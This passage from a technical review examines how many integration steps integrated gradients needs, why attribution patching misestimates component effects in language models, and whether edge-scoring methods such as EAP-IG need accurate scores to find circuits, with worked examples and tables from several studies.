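| 5 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0 |

With one step, the calculation misses both features completely and still gets a perfect gap.

The ranking can be wrong too. Suppose F also contains a term 0.44x₃, and x₃ runs from 0 to 2 like the others. Its attribution is 0.88 at any step count because its slope is constant. The true attributions of x₁ and x₂ are larger in magnitude than that of x₃, but at 5 or 10 steps x₃ ranks first, and the gap is still zero.

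The example is contrived because its two features reach their corners at the same moment and with equal weight. But opposing contributions are common in networks, and a metric such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is one quantity minus another. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, warn that a small gap can hide individual errors that cancel.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) report something similar in a trained network in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. They extend integrated gradients from input features to paths, which are chains of connected neurons from the input to the output. The attributions of all the paths that start at a pixel add up to that pixel's ordinary attribution. In a small ReLU network that reads handwritten digits, they followed 16,384 paths from a single neuron to the score for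 the digit 3, using 1,012 images of threes and a black baseline.

At eight steps the completeness gap was already below 1% of the output change, yet all 16,384 of these paths scored exactly zero on 179 of the images. At 16 steps this happened on only 38 images. A ReLU neuron passes no gradient while it is off, so this neuron was probably on for only a short stretch of the line that contained none of the eight points. Its true contribution to those images was probably small, but a researcher who stopped at eight steps because the gap looked fine would have concluded that it was zero.

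### How many steps researchers use

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) recommended 20 to 300 steps, which they found enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They advised developers to check that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, and to use more steps if they don't. For a translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. Captum's default is 50 points with the Gauss-Legendre rule.

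Recent language models can require more steps. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. It was larger and more erratic for Qwen, for which they used 1,000 steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so 500 steps take about as much compute as 1,500 forward passes, and they repeated this for every token of the model's answer.

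Their application probably didn't need such precision. They used the attributions only to pick the five most important words in a question, then asked the model to revise its explanation with those words in mind. The choice of five words had to be stable, but the sweep tracked only the gap. They also ranked words by summing the absolute values of token scores, so errors that cancel in the gap would not cancel in the ranking.

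Their results suggest that the exact scores mattered little. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it omitted an inserted word that had changed the model's answer. After two rounds of revision, 36.8% of explanations were unfaithful when integrated gradients was used to choose the important words, 36.6% when attention weights were used, which need no integration, and 37.5% when the model named the words itself.

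Step counts don't transfer well between inputs either. When Liu and colleagues also applied their method to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the gap at 512 steps was 0.05% of the output change for pictures of mailbags, 0.2% for pill bottles and 1.1% for convertibles. For pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% at 128 steps and 0.9% at 256. The implied order of convergence is therefore 1 for the first doubling and about 2.2 for the second, so these runs do not yet show a settled rate. Each figure is the gap for a class average, so a positive gap on one picture can offset a negative one on another.

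Some models need very few steps. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) built a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models that uses four steps by default. They tested it on 50 random forecasts and on 50 that the model got badly wrong. For each number of steps m, they measured the gap and how well attributions at m steps correlated with those at 2m, both for the maps of individual scores and for the rankings of input variables. Maps and rankings seemed to settle from four steps on. In the badly wrong group, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the output change. But the gap varied a lot and was sometimes above 5%, so they suggest eight steps for users with a graphics processor.

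They also compared four steps with 64 for forecasts of Hurricane Laura in 2020. Four steps recovered 99.4% of the change in the temperature forecast and 98.8% of the change in the precipitation forecast, and the maps looked much the same as with 64. Two variables swapped places in the temperature ranking. The weather model is probably easy to integrate because it copies the latest value of each field to its output and adds a correction, which makes much of the output linear in the input. Their test can miss changes in scale because it uses correlation. If every attribution rose by 10% between m and 2m steps, the correlation would still be 1.

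Achara and colleagues found the clearest case of rankings converging before values. Their classifier answers multiple-choice questions and gives each option a lower and an upper probability. They attribute the difference between the two, which they call the width, to the prompt's tokens. They began with Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that randomly samples baselines and points on the line, and repeated the calculation with different numbers of samples on four synthetic questions. The table gives medians and the tolerances they applied.

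| Baseline | Rank correlation between runs | Relative change in values | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.065 |
| A matched prompt | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Zero embeddings | 0.984 | 0.338 | 0.643 |
| Tolerance | at least 0.95 | at most 0.10 | at most 0.01 |

All three baselines passed the test on token rankings but failed it on the gap between the sum of the scores and the total they should add up to. With zero embeddings the gap was 0.64, and the width can't exceed 1. Two runs can therefore rank the tokens almost identically while their scores miss the total by more than half the maximum width. The agreement doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because both runs may share the same error.

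They then switched to integrated gradients with evenly refined points and 32-bit arithmetic. With the matched prompts as baselines, the largest gap fell to about 0.00001. For one question, they also used 128 other prompts as baselines. 512 points were enough for 123 of these, and the other five needed 2,048.

The step counts in these studies run from 4 to 2,048, and the researchers compared different things before settling on them:

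| Study | Model | Steps | What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues | Image, text and chemistry models | 20–300 | Total | Within 5% |
| Wang and Atanasova | Four language models | 500 or 1,000 | Total | Gap levels off |
| Liu and colleagues | Digit classifier | 64 | Total, values, top-k sets | All three stable |
| Liu and colleagues | Vision transformer | 512 | Total | Gap of 0.05% to 1.1% |
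| Achara and colleagues | Language-model classifier | 512–2,048 | Total, values, rankings | All within tolerance |
| Lucatelli and colleagues | Weather model | 4 or 8 | Total, maps, rankings | Maps and rankings stable, total less so |
| Michiels and colleagues | Regression on synthetic data | 100 | Total | Gap halves with each doubling |
| Feng and colleagues | Polynomial graph networks | 8 | Total | Exact up to rounding |

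For the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues used 512 steps as the reference. At 64 steps, the errors in individual paths were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical path's contribution. The lists of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 paths each overlapped its reference list by more than 90% on the vast majority of images.

A study that needs only a ranking can often use fewer steps than one that reports values. Feng and colleagues ranked the nodes of each graph and measured how much the prediction changed when they scrambled the top ones. On the same polynomial networks, ordinary integrated gradients with 50 points did almost exactly as well as the exact calculation. EAP-IG, which uses gradients to choose the connections in a circuit, commonly takes only about five steps. Michiels and colleagues argue that their remaining gap is unlikely to matter because they evaluate only rankings. That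 is plausible, but the size of the gap can't establish that the ranking is reliable, since x₃ ranked first in the example above even though the gap was zero.

### Comparing step counts feature by feature

Comparing each feature's attribution at m and 2m steps fixes the blind spot. A simple measure is the largest change in any feature's attribution, divided by the largest attribution. In the two-feature example, going from 10 to 20 steps changes the magnitude of each attribution from 0.8 to 0.9, which shows that neither run has converged.

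A single doubling is not quite enough, however. In the same example, 5 and 10 steps both give 0.8, which is 20% wrong, because the 10-step grid includes the corner of g at x = 1, where PyTorch sets the gradient of ReLU to zero. A third run at 20 steps reveals the error. Such coincidences should be rare across thousands of features, but a third run also lets us estimate the observed order of convergence, and a sensible order is better evidence than two answers that happen to agree.

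For text, researchers should compare resolutions before they combine scores. Each token has hundreds or thousands of embedding coordinates, and adding their scores into one per token lets more errors cancel. Achara and colleagues compare the full lists of coordinates. For their refined calculations, they require a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between two resolutions, a relative difference of at most 10%, a rank correlation of at least 0.95 and an overlap of at least 80% among the top three tokens. They also check the gap for each baseline separately before averaging. They say they chose these thresholds for their own study, and a claim about small differences between tokens would need stricter ones.

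Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic limits how much adding integration steps can help, and one reported calculation on Llama-2 gave no finite values in fp16. If the gap levels off early, repeating a few attributions in 32-bit arithmetic should show whether rounding is the cause.

Comparing estimates at 50, 100 and 200 steps need not take much computation. With some integration rules, the points for 50 steps are also among the points for 100 and 200 steps, so a researcher who runs 200 steps and saves the gradients can calculate all three estimates without another pass through the network. Gauss-Legendre points, Captum's default, don't coincide in this way, so the same test takes 50 + 100 + 200 = 350 gradients.

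## The error of attribution patching

Attribution patching amounts to integrated gradients with a single step. Nanda justified it by treating the model as locally linear in its activations. Since 2024, researchers have compared its estimates with exact patches and found that the error is often small for a typical attention head or neuron but can be large for the components that matter most. Using more prompts doesn't remove this error.

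### The Taylor expansion

Let f(t) = M(a + tδ), so that f(0) is the metric before the patch and f(1) the metric after it. Taylor's theorem gives

f(1) − f(0) = f′(0) + ½ f″(0) + remainder.

The left side is the exact effect, and f′(0) is ∇M(a) · δ, the attribution-patching estimate. The next term uses the Hessian, H, which is the table of second derivatives of M for every pair of numbers in the activation. In this notation f″(0) is δᵀHδ, the rate at which the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Zhang and Wang therefore write

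exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ,

where Φ is the remainder. To bound it, they assume that the Hessian changes by at most L₃ times the distance moved. A fraction t of the way along the patch, f″ then differs from f″(0) by at most L₃t‖δ‖³, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Taylor's theorem weights this difference by 1 − t, and the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so

|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6.

For M(a) = a² with a = 1 and δ = 1, the Hessian is 2, so the quadratic term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which is the entire error of attribution patching. For M(a) = a³ with the same a and δ, the exact effect is 7 and the attribution patching estimate is 3. The quadratic term adds another 3, leaving a remainder of 1.

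Halving δ would cut the quadratic term to a quarter and the cubic bound to an eighth, but the two prompts determine δ, so a researcher can't shrink it like a step size without measuring the effect of a different patch. Components with big patches will keep their big errors unless the researcher changes the method. Zhang and Wang's results for Pythia-410M, one of a family of open models built for research, show this. They used prompts that ask for a fact and corrupted each one by replacing its third token with a random token. The table shows the median error relative to the exact effect, before and after they added the quadratic term.

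| Component of Pythia-410M | Attribution patching | With quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| MLP neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| MLP neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

### Where the curvature comes from

The two rows for MLP neurons compare patching a neuron just before its activation function with patching it just after. Both have exactly the same effect, but the linear estimate is much more accurate after the activation function. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before and 6.2% after. Researchers can get this improvement without extra computation by applying the gradient estimate after the activation function.

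Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind had used the same idea for attention in *AtP* (2024), which tested attribution patching on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They were mainly concerned with important components that get small estimates. An exact patch soon exposes an estimate that is too large, because researchers routinely check the top of the list, but few would check a component thousands of places further down.

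Researchers have found two causes of this error. One is saturated attention. An attention head converts scores into weights with the softmax, which is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. If only one position's score changes, its weight follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that score relative to the others. Suppose the patch lowers s from 6 to −2. The weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at s = 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.02. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.10, still only a ninth of the true change.

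To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly for each patch and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores, takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They call the method with both changes AtP\*. Blocking gradients helped less over a set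 of prompts than on a single pair, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

Zhang and Wang argue that such fixes miss the main problem, since most of the error comes from the network downstream and not from the nonlinearity at the component itself. For attention head outputs this is true almost by construction, because the patch comes after the head's own softmax. But in their figures for neurons before the activation function, moving the patch past a single nonlinearity removed most of the error.

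Their evidence on neurons is a comparison between the curvature of the activation function, φ″(z), and the curvature of the metric. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). But if h = φ(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives the metric's curvature as

M″(h) φ′(z)² + M′(h) φ″(z).

In the error, the activation function's curvature is multiplied by M′(h), the slope of the metric, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Zhang and Wang's local correction, ½φ″(z)δ², omits this factor, so it would do badly even if the local term accounted for all of the error.

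### Adding the second-order term

The Hessian of a 768-number activation has about 590,000 entries, too many to compute for every component. But the correction needs only the vector Hδ, called the Hessian-vector product (HVP), which a program can compute without building H. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to a. In the toy case, the gradient is 2a, and its product with δ = 1 is also 2a. The derivative of 2a is 2, which equals Hδ. The correction is then half the dot product of δ and Hδ, or ½δᵀHδ. The whole calculation takes one forward and two backward passes.

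A quadratic can also overshoot when the patch is large. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts, each of length s = δ/K, and adds up

∇M(aₖ) · s + ½ sᵀH(aₖ)s

at the start of each part. Every part leaves a remainder of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³), and there are K of them, so the total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). In the terms of numerical analysis, the method is second order. For M(a) = a³, one step gives 6 and two steps give 6.75. The exact answer is 7, so doubling the steps cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, as the bound predicts.

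Zhang and Wang compared these corrections with exact patches in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. They used the indirect-object task (IOI), factual completion, and a task in which the model has to complete a year with a later one. For each task, they took the five components with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates, and divided by the range of exact effects. An error of 18% therefore means that the estimates for these five components were off by 18% of that range on average.

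The last column of the table is an estimate of the error with unlimited steps. It is not from their paper, but was calculated by applying Richardson extrapolation to the one-step and five-step figures, assuming second-order convergence.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | IG, ten steps | HVP, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 2.6% |
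| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% | 31.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% | 64.4% |

On GPT-2 small, the corrections remove about five-sixths of the error in five steps. On Pythia's indirect-object task, a single step more than doubles the error, because the patch is so large that the quadratic approximation fitted at the starting point is less accurate than the linear one. With more steps, the error falls and levels off after about ten.

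(The table omits the task about years because the published figures for it conflict. For GPT-2 small, the main results put five-step HVP at 23.33% and IG at 32.98%, but an appendix gives the difference between them as 0.16 percentage points.)

### Two methods that agree on the wrong answer

Integrated gradients (IG) along the patch of a single component should converge to the exact effect, by completeness. The IG error in the table is therefore each component's completeness gap, averaged over the top five. It should go to zero with enough steps, and so should the error of multi-step HVP. If the HVP error were shrinking as 1/K², five steps would leave 1/25 of the one-step error. That would be 0.5% for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and 1.7% for Gemma on facts, but the reported errors are 2.97% and 40.66%.

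On Gemma, five-step HVP and ten-step IG both settle about 40% away from the effect that an exact patch measures. They differ from each other by only 0.09 percentage points, and the extrapolated value agrees with both, so the calculation appears to have converged by the usual standards. On Pythia's indirect-object task, the two methods settle at an error of around 17%, and taking more steps doesn't reduce it. IG's error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35.

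The extrapolation is rough because it uses averages of absolute errors and because one step is clearly outside the asymptotic range for Pythia. But no plausible correction would reduce 40% to zero.

Zhang and Wang don't explain the gap in their appendices. They state in one that IG on a single head recovers the exact patching effect, which is correct in theory but makes the figures harder to understand. One possible cause is that the metric bends so sharply along the patch that even 35 points miss it, although two different methods would then be unlikely to agree so closely. Rounding might contribute, because the calculations kept gradients in 32 bits but used mixed precision elsewhere. The estimates and the exact patches might also describe slightly different interventions, for instance because they cover different token positions. A mistake affecting every head seems less likely, because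 the quadratic term cut the median error across all of Gemma's heads from 7.4% to 0.8% on similar prompts. The gap therefore seems to be concentrated in the heads with the largest effects.

Finding out would take little compute. One could take a single head with a large discrepancy, compute M(a + tδ) in 32-bit arithmetic at a hundred values of t, and plot the curve. The difference between its endpoints must equal the exact effect, or else the interventions differ or the code has a bug. If the two match, the curve will show any bend that the integration missed.

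Until someone does this, the 51.71% for Gemma shouldn't count as linearisation error, because refining the calculation removes only 11 of those 52 percentage points. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, refining it removes 15 of 18 points, and the Taylor analysis accounts for most of the error there.

### A warning score

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

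R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a) · δ|),

which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. (Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate.) In the toy case M(a) = a² it is 1/2. If α is the largest possible remainder divided by the quadratic term, and α is below 1, then the true error relative to the estimate lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R. The score is therefore accurate when the patch is small enough for the quadratic term to dominate. Calculating α requires L₃, which they estimated from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can easily miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, so some failures are to be expected.

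They tested whether the score could identify estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%. Out of every 100 components, about 16 had bad estimates, and the score flagged 14 of those along with 26 others. That is acceptable for deciding which estimates to recheck, but not for discarding results. The share of flagged components also varies a lot. In another experiment on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7%.

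Zhang and Wang propose screening every component with attribution patching, flagging the doubtful ones by their score, and applying the HVP correction only to those. This saves less computation than it appears to, because the score already requires computing δᵀHδ, and the correction only adds half of that value to the estimate. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

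For example, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which belongs to the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. Over 50 prompts, the head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching gave an estimate of 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who used this ranking to keep the top 26 heads, the number in the hand-traced circuit, would have left it out. Adding the quadratic term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

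The head's reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, far above the threshold. The actual error was 3.4 times the uncorrected estimate, so the score correctly indicated that the estimate was unreliable but understated the error. The correction added 0.230 and left 0.361 of the effect missing.

Good summary statistics can mask errors like this. Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree over all pairs of heads, was 0.568 for attribution patching and 0.567 after the correction, so it showed no improvement.

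### Corrections that cost more than the exact answer

One backward pass yields the gradient for every component, but second derivatives don't separate so easily. If a program computes a single Hessian-vector product for all components together, the part belonging to component i is

Hᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ,

with the sum over all the other components. Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching i alone. The rest describes how i would interact with the others if the researcher patched everything at once.

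These interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the two for attention heads in Qwen3-8B. With 32 heads, the combined size of a typical head's interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares) was 5.8 times its own curvature. With all 1,152 heads, it was 77 times. According to one of Zhang and Wang's appendices, they compute the product for all components jointly and then project it onto each one. That would explain how they corrected every component of Pythia-410M in 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. But computing the product jointly seems to conflict with their formula, which includes only each component's own curvature.

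Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component avoids the interactions but makes the correction pointless. Each product takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch takes one forward pass and has no linearisation error. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that one product took about as long as 15 batched exact patches. On Gemma-2-9B, the five-step correction of 256 neurons on the indirect-object task took 169 seconds per layer, while exactly patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds.

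The same objection applies to integrated gradients for single components. Both are useful for studying why attribution patching fails. A researcher who wants to find the effect of a particular head would do better to measure it.

### Errors that survive averaging

Averaging over many prompts reduces random linearisation errors but not systematic ones. Suppose attribution patching understates a head's effect by 0.05 on average, and the estimates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the mean from 0.02 to 0.002, but the estimate is still 0.05 too low. Bootstrapping over the prompts would produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

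Zhang and colleagues found that real errors behave much like this. They studied the attention heads of two Qwen models on three tasks: indirect objects, facts, and subject–verb agreement. They averaged each head's error over 100 groups of prompts, then summed the averages across heads, with and without their signs. The signed total was 81% to 96% as large as the unsigned one, so nearly all of the error had the same sign. The errors also recurred across prompts: when they split 50 other groups into two halves, the heads' average errors in one half had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.81 with those in the other.

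An error that repeats can be learned from a few exact measurements, and their method, Guided-AP, does this in two ways.

Guided-AP works on a single prompt and needs no earlier data. Given 256 exact patches per layer, it uses 64 on a sample of neurons covering the full range of estimated effects. It takes the median error in the sample and shifts every unmeasured estimate by that amount. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues compared it with using the same computing time to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates, leaving the other estimates unchanged. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% less error on indirect objects, 26% less on facts and 20% less on subject–verb agreement.

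How well a correction works depends on which neurons are used to estimate it. Shifting the other neurons' estimates by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates gave worse results than no shift in eight of nine settings, and it nearly doubled the error on Gemma's indirect-object task. Researchers who check only their top-ranked components learn little about the errors of the others.

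A shared shift could come from rounding error instead of curvature. Every effect is a difference from the same clean run, so a rounding error in that run's score would move all the effects by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the last stage of the model in 64 bits and refitted the shift. The improvement on Gemma's indirect-object task fell only from 17.4% to 16.3%. Rounding in the last stage therefore explains little of the improvement, though the rest of the network still ran in 32 bits.

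The error was also small before any correction. Summed over all neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, the errors of plain attribution patching were 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects. Both Guided-AP and the simpler alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Because patches to neurons are small, many studies of neurons could use uncorrected attribution patching with a few exact checks.

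The second version of Guided-AP corrects averages over many prompts. It makes 1,600 exact measurements on the calibration prompts, computes each measured head's mean error, and adds that to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On the factual task, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. Averaging the 1,600 exact effects without using the gradient estimates gave errors 6 to 15 times larger than Guided-AP's, so the gradient estimates evidently contain useful information even when biased.

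But the correction also raised the error for Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect-object task by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because the method measures a head mostly on prompts where its estimated effect is large, and the estimation errors on those prompts may not be typical. They found no clear benefit for subject–verb agreement on either model. Anyone using such a correction needs a separate set of exact measurements to check whether it helps.

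### Bounding what the estimates missed

Even after a good correction, an important component may still be hidden among the low-ranked ones. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, far too many to patch one by one. Kramár and colleagues showed how to bound the size of any missed effect without checking them all.

Their test starts after the researcher has set aside the top-ranked components, 1,024 in their example. It patches random subsets of the remaining components, with many components in each subset, and records the change in the metric. For each component, it compares the average change in runs that included it with the average in runs that didn't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect, and a single run provides data on every component.

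The next step is a significance test whose null hypothesis is that at least one remaining component has an effect of θ or more, the reverse of the usual assumption of no effect. The smallest θ for which the test rejects this hypothesis at the 1% level is a 99% upper bound on any effect the ranking missed. When the ranking had missed one large effect on a single pair of prompts, the bound fell fairly early to about the size of that effect and stayed there. When it had missed no large effect, the bound kept falling as more subsets were run. The test works especially well for effects averaged over many prompts, because each run can use a different prompt.

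The bound depends on effects being additive. If two heads back each other up, patching either one alone may have no effect, while patching both may have a large one. Kramár and colleagues show that, under a simple model of such interactions, the bias is proportional to the fraction of components in each subset. Smaller subsets therefore give a more trustworthy bound, but each component appears in fewer of them, so the test needs more runs.

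## Does finding a circuit need accurate scores?

Researchers who look for circuits usually need scores only to rank connections. They keep the top few hundred, then measure directly whether the remaining circuit still does the task. If it does, a 40% error in some scores seems harmless, and testing whether the scores converge looks like a waste of compute. This is a serious objection to requiring step-size sweeps, and some of the evidence supports it.

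### How EAP and EAP-IG work

An edge runs from one component, u, to a later component, v. Since v's input is the sum of the outputs of everything before it, an experimenter can corrupt one edge by changing only u's contribution to v. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and edge attribution patching (EAP) scores them all together:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every component's output, z′ᵤ.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the outputs zᵤ. One backward pass then gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every component's input, ∇ᵥM.
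3. Score each edge as (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM.
4. Keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores, or start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit.
5. Delete any component left with no incoming or no outgoing edges.

Testing the resulting circuit needs no gradients. The experimenter runs the clean prompts, sends corrupted values through every edge outside the circuit, and rescales the metric so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the full model 1. (Other kinds of ablation can give a different faithfulness for the same circuit.)

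*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which changes the second step. The metric can be flat at the clean prompt, and EAP then gives an important edge a score near zero. EAP-IG instead blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m equal steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the m gradients. It keeps the factor z′ᵤ − zᵤ and reduces to EAP when m = 1.

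### The sweep behind the five-step habit

Hanna and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 steps on the indirect object identification (IOI), Gender-Bias and Greater-Than tasks. In Gender-Bias, the model continues sentences such as "The nurse said that" with a pronoun. In Greater-Than, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose an end year after 1741. The Greater-Than circuits were unfaithful with two steps, but with three or more, faithfulness was high and similar on all three tasks. They adopted five steps to leave a margin.

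They suggest two possible reasons why so few steps are enough. One is that "an accurate approximation is not very important" for this purpose. The other is that the clean and corrupted prompts are so alike that the path between them is short and easy to integrate, in which case the scores might already be accurate at five steps. Comparing the scores at 5 and 50 steps would help distinguish these explanations, but the sweep measured only faithfulness.

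Other results in the paper favour the first reason. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer than EAP's to the exact patching effects, and the difference between the two methods was tiny compared with their errors. EAP ranked the full set of edges better, but EAP-IG's top 50 or so edges matched those from exact patching more closely, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, with no points in between, matched or beat five-step EAP-IG on five of six tasks. This average is the trapezoid rule with one step. Two-step EAP-IG also uses two gradients, but takes them halfway along the path and at the clean end, and it did worse. The placement of the points seems to matter as well as their number, as it did for the quadrature rules.

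### What more steps would converge to

Unlike integrated gradients on a single component, EAP-IG generally doesn't converge to the exact patching effect, because it changes the whole input and so changes every component at once. Zhang and Wang point out that its scores therefore include interactions between components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also call its integral misspecified, because it multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change, even if most of that change happens in one part of the path.

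Suppose, for example, that the input x goes from 0 to 1, a component computes y = x², and the metric is M = y². Patching y from 1 to 0 changes the metric by exactly 1. The gradient of M with respect to y is 2y = 2x², so the size of the EAP-IG score is the average of 2x² over the m points.

| Steps | EAP-IG score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1 |
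| 10 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| No limit | 0.67 | 1 |

The calculation converges to two-thirds of the exact effect, and five steps give a more accurate estimate than fifty. Weighting each gradient by how much y changes over that step would fix this, as in the conductance method that Arora and colleagues describe. For EAP-IG itself, the example supports the objectors' case, since a researcher who uses ten times the compute to refine the scores may get worse estimates of the patching effects.

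### Larger models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is now the main way to compare circuit-finding methods. It covers four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits harmful components may outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best.

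The table gives some CMD scores, including figures for RelP from Arora and colleagues. RelP does not change the forward pass, but it treats attention weights and some other nonlinear factors as constants in the backward pass.

| Method | Gradients per prompt | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
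| EAP | 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 1 or 5 | – | – | 0.08 |

Using five gradients instead of one makes the circuits much better on Qwen but slightly worse on average on Llama, mostly because of multiple-choice questions. Neither comparison tests any other number of gradients. Mueller and colleagues used five because Hanna and colleagues did, so a setting tested on three tasks in GPT-2 small is now used on a model more than 60 times as large.

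Exact patching did much worse than EAP and EAP-IG on Qwen even though its scores have no approximation error. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because exact patching is slow. They also note that scoring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. In either case, accurate scores for single edges don't guarantee a good circuit.

Still, more accurate scores often help. Zhang and Wang applied their second-order correction to single edges and ran the benchmark on six combinations of model and task. With five steps, the corrected scores beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of the six. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen, for example, they had a lower (better) CMD than EAP-IG, 0.027 compared with 0.070. The exception was the indirect-object task on Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had a much higher CPR (3.29 compared with 2.15)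 and plain EAP had the best CMD. Using five steps instead of one raised CPR in all six combinations and improved CMD in four.

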